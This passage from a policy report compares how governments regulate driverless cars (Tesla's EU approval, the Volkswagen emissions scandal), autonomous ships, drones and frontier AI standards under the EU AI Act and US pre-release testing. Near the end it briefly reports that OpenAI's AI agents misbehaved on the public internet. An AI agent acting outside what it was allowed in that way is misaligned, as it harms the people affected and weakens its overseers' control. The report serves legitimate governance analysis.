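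Finland took longer. Traficom viewed the system favorably overall and found that it often made safer decisions than a human driver. But its officials worried about sudden mistakes on slippery roads, because a driver with their hands off the wheel must first grab it while the system may be turning it. Some Teslas have an unusually shaped steering wheel that makes this harder. The officials also questioned overtaking on Finland's two-way highways, where bends and hills can block the cameras' view. Only about 6,500 cars in Finland, or 0.24% of passenger cars, could use the system, so officials saw little reason to hurry.

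Tesla had told regulators in a confidential presentation that it expected EU-wide approval in the second or third quarter of 2026, according to ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show*. The committee met twice without voting. The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reported that it then moved a meeting from 1 December to 15 December.

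The larger countries used the delay to bargain. France had initially said it would oppose the system in its existing form. On 6 October, Germany's transport ministry announced that it would support approval if the speed margin was no more than 10%, and Tesla offered to change the system's name, according to Nedelea in *Tesla FSD Just Got The Green Light From Germany*. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers. The speed margin now returns to zero each time the car starts, and drivers must hold the wheel at speeds above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*.

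On 4 December France's transport minister said his country would vote in favour (Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026)). His ministry had asked Tesla for closer monitoring of the system in France. Two days earlier, Jakobi had reported that the Commission and the other parties still thought further technical changes were needed before EU-wide approval.

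France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands together have about half of the EU's population. If all four vote yes, Tesla still needs at least 11 more countries that together have about 14% of the population. Tesla made concessions because France and Germany, which have about a third of the population, could have blocked the proposal with the help of two smaller sceptics such as Sweden and Finland.

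Under Article 39, if the Commission formally refused the system, approvals in the countries that have already accepted it would end six months after that decision. Another meeting without a vote would not start the six-month period.

### Speed, evidence and a closed file

The most persistent critic is the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a non-profit that campaigns for road safety. It says it does not oppose the technology in principle, but it has asked governments to wait for independent evidence.

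ETSC's most specific objection was that the speed margin breached both UN and EU rules. At 50% above the limit, a car could travel at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, which makes its braking distance 2.25 times as long. Tesla defended the margin by saying that the system sometimes misreads the limit, and that a car strictly obeying the limit can disrupt traffic when other drivers do not. Traficom noted that the system adapts its speed to the situation and does not simply drive at the highest speed allowed. But it also noted that the margin made deliberate speeding possible, and that speeding is already very common in Finland.

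Tesla has cut the margin to 10%, which removes most of the danger because the same car could now reach only 55 km/h. ETSC's legal point is harder to dismiss, because Article 39 is for new technologies and concepts, and a button for exceeding the speed limit is hard to describe as either.

ETSC also disputed RDW's statement that correct use of the system contributes positively to road safety. ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026) cites American insurance research that found no convincing evidence of safety benefits beyond those of automatic emergency braking and lane-departure systems, which EU cars must already have. Article 39 requires only that the system be at least as safe as under the ordinary rules. RDW could therefore be right to approve the system even if it prevents no crashes, but its public claim went further than the law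 required.

RDW also changed its own wording. In April it described the system as "safer than other driver assistance systems" because of its strict monitoring of the driver. By June it was calling the system "at least as safe".

RDW reported in June that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". This is weak evidence about serious crashes. Dutch roads have roughly one death per 200 million kilometres driven, so an ordinary fleet would probably also have had no deaths over 24 million kilometres. Another weakness of the comparison from before the approval is that it set test cars against ordinary Teslas, and test drivers may pay more attention than owners who have used the system every day for a year.

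In March 2026 the US National Transportation Safety Board linked two fatal crashes to drivers' excessive trust in driver assistance. NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system runs red lights and whether it warns drivers when its cameras have poor visibility. Popa also describes 43 videos, collected by NBC News, of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. Some owners trick the driver monitoring with sunglasses, doll heads or photographs of themselves.

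RDW replied that the European and American versions use different software and are not comparable. That may answer the question about red lights, if the European software handles them differently. It does less to address the concern about trust, because drivers in both places can lose concentration when a car usually drives well. ETSC asked RDW nine questions, including how it had assessed drivers' attention over weeks and months. RDW's June explanation describes its tests and later monitoring in general terms but does not discuss this point.

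The public cannot check the evidence. According to Popa, the assessment has been confidential since 2024 at Tesla's request. RDW says manufacturers give it commercially sensitive information, so it cannot always explain its findings in detail. Tesla publishes a summary, *Article 39*, in which it claims equal or better safety on collision rates and other measures, but ETSC wants the evidence to come from someone other than the manufacturer. In June ETSC (2026) cited a Reuters report that Tesla had shown European regulators misleading safety data. RDW says it verified Tesla's data and did not rely on the company alone.

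Other governments can see more than the public, because the approving authority must send them its file. ETSC also objects that the committee meets in private. A vote in favour obliges the Commission to rewrite the rules, so ETSC considers the vote a major policy decision that should follow a public debate.

Responsibility after approval is also unclear. RDW now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly. In July a Swiss representative asked whether RDW would also do this monitoring for countries that accepted its approval. RDW answered that if a situation arose in such a country, it would discuss it with that country's authorities. Europe has no equivalent of the American safety board to investigate crashes independently, and a software fault in one car could be present in thousands of others.

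### The precedent of Volkswagen

Concern about relying on one national authority long predates Tesla's application. Under the EU's previous law, a manufacturer could take a new model to the authority of any member state, and the others had to accept that authority's approval. Authorities earned fees from this work, and manufacturers paid the laboratories that did the tests. Like a shipowner choosing an open registry, a carmaker could avoid an authority that examined its models closely.

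Volkswagen's diesel cars passed type approval under this system. Their software detected the laboratory test and ran the exhaust controls fully only while it lasted, so the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. EU law had banned such "defeat devices" since 2007, but the authorities mostly tested cars in the laboratory.

The discovery came from the United States, where in 2014 researchers at West Virginia University, working for the non-profit International Council on Clean Transportation, published measurements from diesel cars on the road. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit. Californian and federal regulators spent more than a year demanding an explanation and threatened not to certify the next year's models. Volkswagen then admitted the deception, and the US Environmental Protection Agency made it public in September 2015. About 11 million cars worldwide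 had the software, roughly 8.5 million of them in Europe.

The United States uses self-certification for vehicle safety, but its environmental regulators certify emissions before sale, and Volkswagen deceived them too. Unlike European regulators, they pursued the road measurements and could keep new models out of the entire American market. The case therefore does not show that American self-certification works better than European type approval.

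European officials also had evidence, since the Commission's own research centre reported in 2011 that diesel cars emitted much more on the road than in the laboratory. But only the authority that had approved a car could withdraw the approval, and it had little reason to expose its own mistake or harm a major employer. In December 2016 the Commission opened legal proceedings against Germany, Luxembourg, Spain and the United Kingdom, whose authorities had approved Volkswagen group cars, for failing to penalise the company.

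Negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament reached a deal on a new law in December 2017. It covered penalties, administrative fines and defeat devices, according to the Council of the EU. The law passed in 2018 and has applied since September 2020. It changed several things:

- National authorities must test cars already on the market, with at least one test a year for every 40,000 new vehicles registered in the country and never fewer than five.
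- The Commission can test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine companies up to €30,000 for each car that breaks the rules.
- A country can act against a dangerous or non-compliant car on its own territory without waiting for the authority that approved it.
- The Commission reviews how national authorities grant approvals, and the laboratories that work for them face stricter checks.

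Manufacturers can still choose their authority, although they may apply to only one for each type of vehicle. The reform mainly made it more likely that somebody else would catch a bad approval later. Later checks work well for exhaust fumes, because a laboratory can test them against a legal limit. Tesla's system has no such limit, so a second authority that disagreed with RDW about how quickly a driver can take back the wheel would have to repeat much of RDW's work or argue from the same file.

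There is no evidence that Tesla went to the Netherlands to find a lenient authority. RDW issues about 50,000 approvals a year, including those for vehicle parts, and it tested this system at length. Yet the Dutch approval had allowed a 50% speed margin, and the changes that France and Germany obtained show that a capable authority can approve something its neighbours consider unsafe.

### What this suggests for Regulation 185

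Approvals under Regulation 185 will give other countries less influence than they have had over Tesla:

| | Tesla's system under Article 39 | A driverless car under Regulation 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Who watches the road | The driver | The software |
| Effect of one country's approval | Valid only there until another country accepts it or the EU authorises it | Every country that applies the regulation must accept it |
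| Influence of other countries before sale | May refuse, run their own tests or vote against | None |
| Influence afterwards | The Commission can refuse authorisation, which ends the approval after six months | Can report a fault to the approving authority and suspend sales while it responds |

France and Germany could obtain changes because nobody could force them to accept the Dutch approval and because Tesla needed their votes. If RDW approved a driverless taxi under Regulation 185, France would have no vote, even if its officials thought the taxi drove too fast past parked cars. France would have to show that the taxi did not match its approval or broke the regulation, which would be difficult because the regulation sets so few numerical limits.

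The difference makes sense because Article 39 covers exceptions to the rules, whereas governments have already agreed on the requirements in Regulation 185. A company that meets common rules should not have to win a new vote for every model. The Tesla case shows how slow that would be, since the committee has still not voted eight months after the Dutch approval. But in Regulation 185, governments have left much of the judgement to whichever authority receives the application.

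Which authority approves a vehicle could therefore matter more for driverless cars than it did for diesel engines. Volkswagen faced the same emissions limit in every EU country and had to cheat to meet it, while a driverless car company with a weak safety case might only need to find officials who accept its choice of comparison driver. Traficom describes the driver's attention as the main way of managing risk in Tesla's system, but a driverless taxi has no driver to make up for an authority's mistake.

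Countries would keep some protection. National traffic law still governs where and how vehicles may operate, although a government would normally have to apply such limits to every manufacturer. The Commission can also test and recall cars within the EU. It has no such powers in Japan or the United Kingdom, which would have to rely on their own regulators and on the 1958 Agreement.

Traficom thinks self-driving vehicles could be on Finnish roads as early as 2028. WP.29's new workshop cannot overturn an approval. An authority that doubts another's judgement will therefore have the most influence if it raises its concerns at the workshop before the first certificate is issued, while the manufacturer can still change the car without a recall.

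## How the cases compare in speed, force and compliance

Governments drafted the 2026 rules for driverless cars in about two years, but they may need 24 years to decide which satellite frequencies drones can use for their control links. The table below shows the number of years between each subject reaching the international agenda and its main binding rules applying.

| Case | Work began | First text | Main binding rules apply from | Years | Who approves | Who checks |
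|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ships | 2017 | 2019: guidelines for trials (voluntary) | 2032, planned | 15 | Flag state | Flag state or a classification society; port inspectors |
| Aircraft | 2007 | 2010: accident investigation (binding) | 2030 for operators, if ICAO postponed the rules | 23 | State of registration; each state overflown must also give permission | State of registration; ICAO audits the states |
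| Drone frequencies | 2007 | 2012: first band (binding) | 2031 at the earliest, for more satellite capacity | 24 | State that licenses the transmitter | National radio authorities |
| AI driving test | 2019 | 2022: three expert reports | None | – | Nobody | Nobody |
| Cars | About 2014 | 2020: motorway traffic jams (binding) | 2027, expected | About 13 | Any country applying the regulation; under self-certification, the manufacturer | Approving authority; other countries can report faults |

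The starting dates are only roughly comparable, because the car figure includes a decade of groundwork with only approximate dates. The order is the same when only drafting is counted, with the car rules taking just under two years, the voluntary MASS Code about four and a half, and ICAO's operator rules nearly seven from the first round of consultation. The dates after 2027 are plans, and governments have already postponed those for ships.

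There is very little evidence on compliance, because the MASS Code is five months old and Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Knowledge of how states behave comes from ordinary ships, airliners and cars.

### Votes, customers and calendars

Voting rules explain little of the difference in speed. WP.29 finished first even though it needs four fifths of the votes for a UN Regulation and consensus for a global technical regulation. ICAO's Council can adopt a standard with 24 votes but took much longer.

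The obligations that follow from a vote seem to matter more. No government has to apply Regulation 185, so a government could vote for it without committing itself to use it. A code written into SOLAS binds every party that does not object in time, so a government with doubts has a reason to slow the drafting.

Demand probably helped too. Thousands of robotaxis were already carrying passengers when WP.29 voted, whereas few ships sail without a crew. But demand may also depend on the rules, since a company has little reason to build a cargo drone for routes it cannot get permission to fly.

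Meeting calendars turn short delays into long ones. WP.29 meets three times a year, so a text that misses one session can go to the next. World radio conferences take place every three or four years, and SOLAS amendments normally enter into force every four years. The drone links were subject to two calendars, ICAO's and the ITU's.

### Coordination and collaboration

Arthur Stein's *Coordination and collaboration* (1982) distinguishes two kinds of problem to explain why states keep some agreements without supervision and cheat on others. In a coordination problem, states want to avoid the same bad outcome, and each gains by doing what the others do. In a collaboration problem, all would be better off if everyone followed a rule, but each does better still by breaking it while the others comply.

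Suppose countries A and B must each choose a radio band for drones that fly between them. A's satellite company already uses band X, and B's uses band Y. The numbers are invented and represent each country's gains.

| | B chooses band X | B chooses band Y |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses band X** | A gets 3, B gets 2 | Both get 0 |
| **A chooses band Y** | Both get 0 | A gets 2, B gets 3 |

If B chooses X, A gets 3 by also choosing X and nothing by choosing Y. Once both use the same band, neither gains by leaving it, even if it would have preferred the other. Stein calls such an agreement self-enforcing. A government might still leave openly to press for a different arrangement, but it gains nothing by cheating in secret.

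Suppose countries A and B accept each other's certificates for driverless vehicles. Proper oversight costs a country 3. Each country's vehicles drive in both countries, so its oversight prevents accidents worth 2 at home and 2 abroad.

| | B pays for oversight | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **A pays for oversight** | Both get 1 | A gets −1, B gets 2 |
| **A does not pay** | A gets 2, B gets −1 | Both get 0 |

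A is better off by 1 if it does not pay, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so neither pays and both get 0, although both would get 1 if they both paid. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Stein's book *Why Nations Cooperate*, which reprints the article, explains that a rule for this situation must define cheating and let each party spot it immediately. His main example is arms control treaties, which contain so much about verification for this reason.

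Penalties can change the result. Let *b* be the benefit of oversight at home, *c* its cost, *q* the chance that other states notice poor oversight, and *L* the loss they then impose. A country gains by paying when

*b* + *qL* > *c*

In the example, *c* exceeds *b* by 1, so an expected loss of more than 1 is enough. Thailand faced a large *L*, but *L* is small for a Pacific island state with few international flights or a country with no cross-border drone services.

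The chance of detection is low when audits are many years apart, or when the evidence about a ship's software is in another country. Goal-based rules lower that chance further, because a lenient authority may not have broken any rule.

The model is probably too pessimistic about oversight. Many governments would pay for it anyway to protect their own passengers, in which case *b* is greater than *c* and there is no dilemma. States also deal with one another repeatedly, so a careless authority risks its reputation. Stein doubted that repeated dealings alone would produce cooperation between states, because the stakes are high and a state can cease to exist. Those reasons apply much more to arms races than to vehicle approvals.

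Stein's distinction between coordination and collaboration problems is more useful for separating the parts of an agreement than for sorting whole cases. Agreeing on a common technical text for driverless cars is largely a coordination problem, since manufacturers and governments both benefit from one set of requirements. Approving cars carefully under that text is a collaboration problem. WP.29 has largely solved the coordination problem, but its workshop for comparing interpretations did not meet until October 2026.

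### Why a coordination problem can take 24 years

Choosing radio frequencies is close to a pure coordination problem, yet it has taken longer than any other case. A rule for such a problem is easier to keep once it exists, but governments still have to agree on which one to adopt.

Stephen Krasner's *Global Communications and National Power* argues that in most disputes over communications, governments were choosing among arrangements in which one side could gain only at another's expense, rather than trying to escape an outcome that was bad for everyone. The result depended on their interests and relative power. The dispute over priority for drone links partly fits this description, because aviation regulators and satellite companies wanted opposite things. The book's account of power fits less well, because the sides were industries and regulators as much as states.

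Coordination can also break down when a band becomes crowded. Stein describes how governments used to claim and register free broadcasting frequencies, which worked while there was room. As more countries became independent, some found the useful frequencies taken. A country that cannot broadcast at all may prefer to cause interference, hoping the other broadcaster gives up. Its choice is then more like the one in the oversight table than the one in the radio table, so governments need rules they can police.

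Lack of knowledge may be another obstacle. In Stein's example, mid-19th-century governments had no agreed account of how diseases spread, and they used quarantine rules against commercial rivals. Discoveries about microbes, mosquitoes and rat fleas later gave them a basis for common rules. Similarly, ICAO had no agreed performance figures for the satellite links, and the IMO wants operating experience before it writes a binding code for ships.

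The car rules are a counterexample, because WP.29 agreed on them without settling how to measure a competent and careful driver. That disagreement may return when governments have to accept each other's approvals.

### When the great powers agree

In a 2007 essay for Cato Unbound, the political scientist Daniel Drezner offered a simpler theory, that governments that regulate the largest markets make the rules others follow. He counted the United States and the European Union as such governments, and China now clearly belongs with them. He called agreement among the great powers "necessary and sufficient" for effective global governance of any cross-border issue.

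The best evidence that their agreement is necessary comes from another IMO negotiation. On 4 December 2026 the IMO's environment committee again failed to agree on the Net-Zero Framework for cutting shipping emissions, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Two weeks of talks produced a three-page outline and no legal text. Critics say this will delay any rules by at least two years, to 2030. The United States led the opposition, alongside Saudi Arabia and other oil producers, and reportedly threatened sanctions on ships and cargo from states that supported the plan.

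The same organisation had adopted the MASS Code in May, so its procedures alone do not explain the failure. But American support was not the only difference between the two texts. The emissions plan includes a levy that would move large sums between countries, whereas the MASS Code is voluntary and costs nothing to governments that do not use it. Large flag states also opposed the emissions plan, so the effect of American opposition is difficult to isolate.

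The car rules are a problem for the claim that great-power agreement is sufficient. The United States, China and the EU all voted for them, but the United States has so far planned only voluntary guidance. Drezner could reply that voting for a text a government may ignore is not real agreement. That would save the theory but make it harder to test, because observers could tell whether the great powers had agreed only after seeing whether they complied.

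The theory is more convincing on enforcement. If Thailand's transport minister was right, the American rating limited Thai airlines in other countries long after ICAO lifted its warning. But the EU's 20-year ban on Kyrgyz airlines suggests that a large market has little influence over a country that can do without it.

Ann Florini, a scholar of global governance, replied in Cato Unbound that Drezner had a useful point but "badly overstates his case". She disputed his view that companies and civil society groups have no real effect. The MASS Code partly supports her, because the transport workers' federation pressed early for attention to the human element, which became a chapter of the Code. But the federation could not vote, and the IMO's working methods already required attention to it.

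### Who shapes the text

The political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed more than 2,000 firms and held over 200 interviews to study private standards bodies, where companies and experts do most of the negotiating. They found that economic power mattered less than organisation at home, and that the winners learned early what was on the agenda and presented a single position. They summarise the study in *The Privatization of Regulation in the World Economy* (The Regulatory Review, 2011).

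This explained why European interests tended to prevail in standards for manufactured goods, where Europe has a coordinated system of national bodies, while American interests tended to prevail in financial reporting. Their chapter *The Politics of Nuts and Bolts—and Nanotechnology* adds that the two main product standards bodies reward early involvement, especially when nobody contests it.

Büthe and Mattli did not write about intergovernmental bodies such as the IMO or WP.29, where states vote, so the cases can only suggest whether their findings apply to such bodies. Early involvement seems to help. China co-chaired the drafting of the car rules and had its own national standard ready five weeks after the vote.

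The evidence on whether countries gain influence by taking a joint position is mixed. Regulation 185 resembles the EU's own 2022 law, but the EU's 27 votes at WP.29 may explain this as much as its organisation does. At the 2023 radio conference, a joint proposal by 13 European countries may have saved the drone resolution from deletion, but they did not get the text they wanted.

### Fifteen months and thirteen years

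Two older IMO agreements show how widely speed can vary within one organisation. The International Ship and Port Facility Security (ISPS) Code requires ships and ports to assess threats and follow security plans. After the September 2001 attacks on the United States, the IMO's Assembly agreed unanimously that November to develop new security measures, according to the Hong Kong Marine Department. Governments adopted the code in December 2002, 15 months after the attacks, and it took effect on 1 July 2004.

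The Ballast Water Management Convention deals with the water that ships carry for stability, which can take invasive species across oceans. Governments adopted it on 13 February 2004, and it entered into force on 8 September 2017, according to IMO's *International Convention for the Control and Management of Ships' Ballast Water*.

Much of the difference comes from the legal form. Governments made the security code part of SOLAS, so tacit acceptance applied. SOLAS already had 148 parties with 98.4% of the world's merchant tonnage, according to UN News' *Strict new UN-sponsored maritime anti-terrorism measures come into force* (2004). The conference set 1 January 2004 as the date of presumed acceptance, according to the ship insurer Steamship Mutual's *IMO Adopts Comprehensive Maritime Security Measures* (2002). That was just over the one-year minimum that SOLAS allows.

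The ballast water rules were a new treaty, so each government had to ratify them. According to the law firm Chalos & Co., the treaty would take effect 12 months after ratification by 30 states with at least 35% of world tonnage. Finland's ratification in September 2016 brought the total to 52 states and 35.14%. Tonnage had delayed the treaty, since the number of states was well above the minimum. A late 2015 count fell 0.44 percentage points short of the tonnage threshold after confusion over the size of Indonesia's fleet.

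Waiting also made the treaty harder to apply. Before it took effect, the trade magazine Seatrade Maritime complained in *The continuing debacle over ratifying the ballast water convention* that the treaty's timetable had expired, treatment technology had changed and the United States had set tougher standards of its own. Shipowners had little reason to spend millions on equipment for a rule with no start date. Two months before entry into force, the IMO gave them at least two more years to comply, and some ships had until September 2024, according to Lloyd's List's *Two-year delay for Ballast Water Management Convention*.

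A crisis can make governments treat a subject as urgent, but not every attack has had this effect. After Palestinian hijackers seized the Italian cruise ship *Achille Lauro* in 1985 and killed a passenger, the IMO issued guidelines on ship security in 1986, and governments adopted a treaty on attacks against shipping in 1988. IMO's *Frequently Asked Questions on Maritime Security* lists the guidelines among the security measures in place before the ISPS Code. Binding rules for security plans came only with that code, after the far larger attacks of September 2001 on the United States, the IMO's most powerful member state. Steamship Mutual described the code as the result of "just over a year's intense work".

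The security code was also easier to draft quickly because it mainly requires assessments, plans, trained officers and certificates, and governments could draw on the earlier guidelines. A crewless ship that sank a ferry might create the same urgency, but drafters would still need to find out how many ships one remote operator can safely watch.

The crisis also did not give every country the staff to apply the rules. On the day the code took effect, 69% of declared port facilities had an approved security plan, and the share later reached 89.5%, according to the International Chamber of Commerce's *IMB says security threats remain, despite new safety measures*. An approved plan may not mean that a port was secure. The IMO could not penalise governments, and it published no list of those that fell short. It expected compliance to come mainly from commercial pressure, because ports could detain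 or turn away ships without a valid certificate.

The IMO plans to bring its binding code for autonomous ships into force through a new chapter of SOLAS, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*. If governments adopt the chapter, tacit acceptance should avoid the long wait for ratification that delayed the ballast water treaty. The main risk of delay therefore comes before adoption, unless governments also need to amend Chapter I of SOLAS, to which tacit acceptance does not apply.

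The security code could take effect so quickly because the treaty, the certificates and the port inspectors already existed. The binding rules for autonomous ships, aircraft and cars also relied on existing arrangements, and radio regulators had a treaty and national authorities to work through. Five cases from established bodies, including one that never produced a rule, cannot show how long governments would need to build such arrangements from nothing. The ballast water treaty suggests that even an established organisation can take more than a decade when it has to collect ratifications for a new agreement.

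## Who writes technical standards for frontier AI

Rule-makers for ships, aircraft and cars could build on existing arrangements, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, has no equivalent. No treaty lets an international body set technical requirements for these models as WP.29 does for cars. As of December 2026, private committees, EU officials, national security agencies and developers each write some of the rules, most of which are voluntary.

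### What a standard would specify

Suppose a company has trained a model that might help someone break into the computers that run a power grid. Regulators would want a standard that covers how to test the model, which results should trigger extra safeguards, how to protect the model from theft, when to report an accident, and how to argue that releasing it is safe.

The tests look for abilities that could endanger the public, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carrying out advanced cyberattacks, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. If a model succeeds at a hacking task in 5% of attempts, a laboratory that lets it try once will usually record a failure, but one that lets it try 20 times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰). Unlike two laboratories measuring a headlamp, two laboratories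 testing this model could therefore report opposite results unless a standard fixes the number of attempts, the tools the model may use and many other conditions.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies with thresholds, which are results at which a company must act, for example by adding safeguards or delaying release. Four more companies joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests models, reports that twelve had published such policies by December 2025. The original policies all had capability thresholds, but each company chose its own.

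Security mainly concerns the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards. RAND, an American research organisation, has outlined four ways to make companies follow a security standard. The government could enforce the standard, or make it a condition of selling AI to federal agencies. An industry consortium could certify companies, or companies could regulate themselves with government help.

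In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) count events that "did or could have caused harm" as incidents, which includes near misses. However, after reports that its AI agents had misbehaved on the public internet, OpenAI acknowledged that the industry had no standard for when and how to disclose such incidents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says It Wants to Create a Standard*.

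A company would bring this evidence together in a safety case, where it could argue that its model is too weak to do serious damage, or that its safeguards would stop anyone who tried to use it to cause such damage. Under Regulation 185, officials can compare a car with a careful human driver. But frontier AI has no agreed comparison, so two regulators could accept the same evidence and still disagree about whether the remaining risk is tolerable.

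### ISO, IEC and the ITU

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each. A standard passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies can take part too. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists SC 42 among the committees the company works with.

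The SC 42 standard that matters most to AI developers is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023. It covers how an organisation that builds or uses AI manages itself, including who is responsible for risks and how faults are corrected. An outside auditor can certify a company against it. As with the safety management system in Regulation 185, certification shows that a company is organised to find problems. The standard has no test of a model's hacking ability and no capability threshold, so a certified company could still release a dangerous model.

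Like ITU-T Recommendations, ISO standards are voluntary, but they influence frontier developers. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* cites ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach.

China leads the drafting of 78 international AI standards, according to the Guangdong news site 南方网's *我国牵头制定78项人工智能国际标准，涉及数据治理、人机交互等关键领域* (2026). Büthe and Mattli found that early involvement brings influence in standards committees. But the subjects named in the headline, data governance and human–computer interaction, are not closely related to dangerous capabilities.

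The ITU works with ISO and IEC on a shared database of AI standards, and the three held an AI standards summit in Seoul in December 2025. The database helps companies find existing standards but adds no requirements for frontier models. The ITU's expert group on AI drivers was more ambitious, but it closed without defining the pass mark it wanted.

### Europe's late standards

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. Governments and the European Parliament added one during negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Act therefore has separate duties for general-purpose models and for "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by their use.

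A program that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if it uses a weak model. A frontier model isn't high-risk merely because it is powerful, but a company that uses one to build a recruitment tool must meet the high-risk duties for that tool.

In 2023 the European Commission asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the technical standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025. These standards are voluntary, but a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the EU AI Act. CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline, and companies faced duties from August 2026 without the standards meant to explain how to meet them.

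In November 2025 the Commission proposed that the duties should start only once the standards were ready, or by a final deadline if they were not. That would have resembled the arrangement that left satellite companies waiting for ICAO. Governments and the Parliament instead agreed on an amendment with fixed dates, which took effect in July 2026. It delayed most high-risk duties by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, according to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026). Duties for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as lifts and toys, moved to 2 August 2028.

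The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", because the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and the EU has only given itself more time. Finishing the late standards would not answer this criticism, because it concerns what the Act requires.

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed cutting the average time to develop a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal would also clarify when "common specifications" can be used if standards are not ready. Even four years is slow for AI. A standard begun when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 would not have appeared until November 2026.

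Outsiders also find it hard to see how the standards are written. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency from the organisations writing them (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The amendment left in place the duties for general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025. The strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

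Independent experts wrote a code of practice that explains how to do this, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its chapter on safety and security covers all five subjects in the power-grid example:

- The developer must assess four risks in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.
- It sets its own levels of acceptable risk and justifies them.
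- It protects the weights against insiders and criminal groups, among others.
- It reports a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, within five days, and a death within ten.
- Before release, it writes a report explaining why the risks are acceptable, which is close to a safety case.

Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, and no Chinese developer was on the list.

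Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself and have it withdrawn from the EU market. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The developer decides whether its own model is safe enough, without advance approval from the AI Office, and officials may check afterwards. This is closer to American self-certification for cars than to the type approval the EU requires for them.

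### American testing before release

The United States has moved in the other direction. In April 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, gave selected partners access to Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an order on the security of such models, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The process has four steps:

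1. Agencies develop a classified set of tests for hacking ability.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners that receive early access.

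The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence. It also covers only cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

The administration finished the framework in early August but has not published it. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* reports that only participating companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, know the details. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and does not restrict open models after release. Leading Chinese models therefore fall outside it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside check.

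On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool, its export control powers, to bar everyone who was not a US national from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The ban covered foreign employees of American companies, and a day later Anthropic suspended both models for all users. On 26 June the government let selected American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the ban, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

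OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, concludes that these steps together amount to licensing, since a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic can hardly treat the government's requests as optional. Adam Conner, who wrote the article, repeated the description in October on the legal site Lawfare. The think tank opposes much of what the administration does, but the article accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

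Conner's description fits the events of June. It is less clear whether the government will treat every strong model the same way, because nobody outside the process can read the framework. A car manufacturer seeking type approval knows the requirements and receives a certificate that other authorities can examine. An American AI developer may receive permission to release a model, but the public does not learn which test the model passed.

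### American states and industry

State laws give developers more choice over which standards to use. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and explain how they use national and international standards in it. That gives ISO standards a small role in American law, although the act doesn't require developers to adopt any particular standard. Laws in New York and Illinois share its main elements, including safety frameworks and incident reports, according to OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*.

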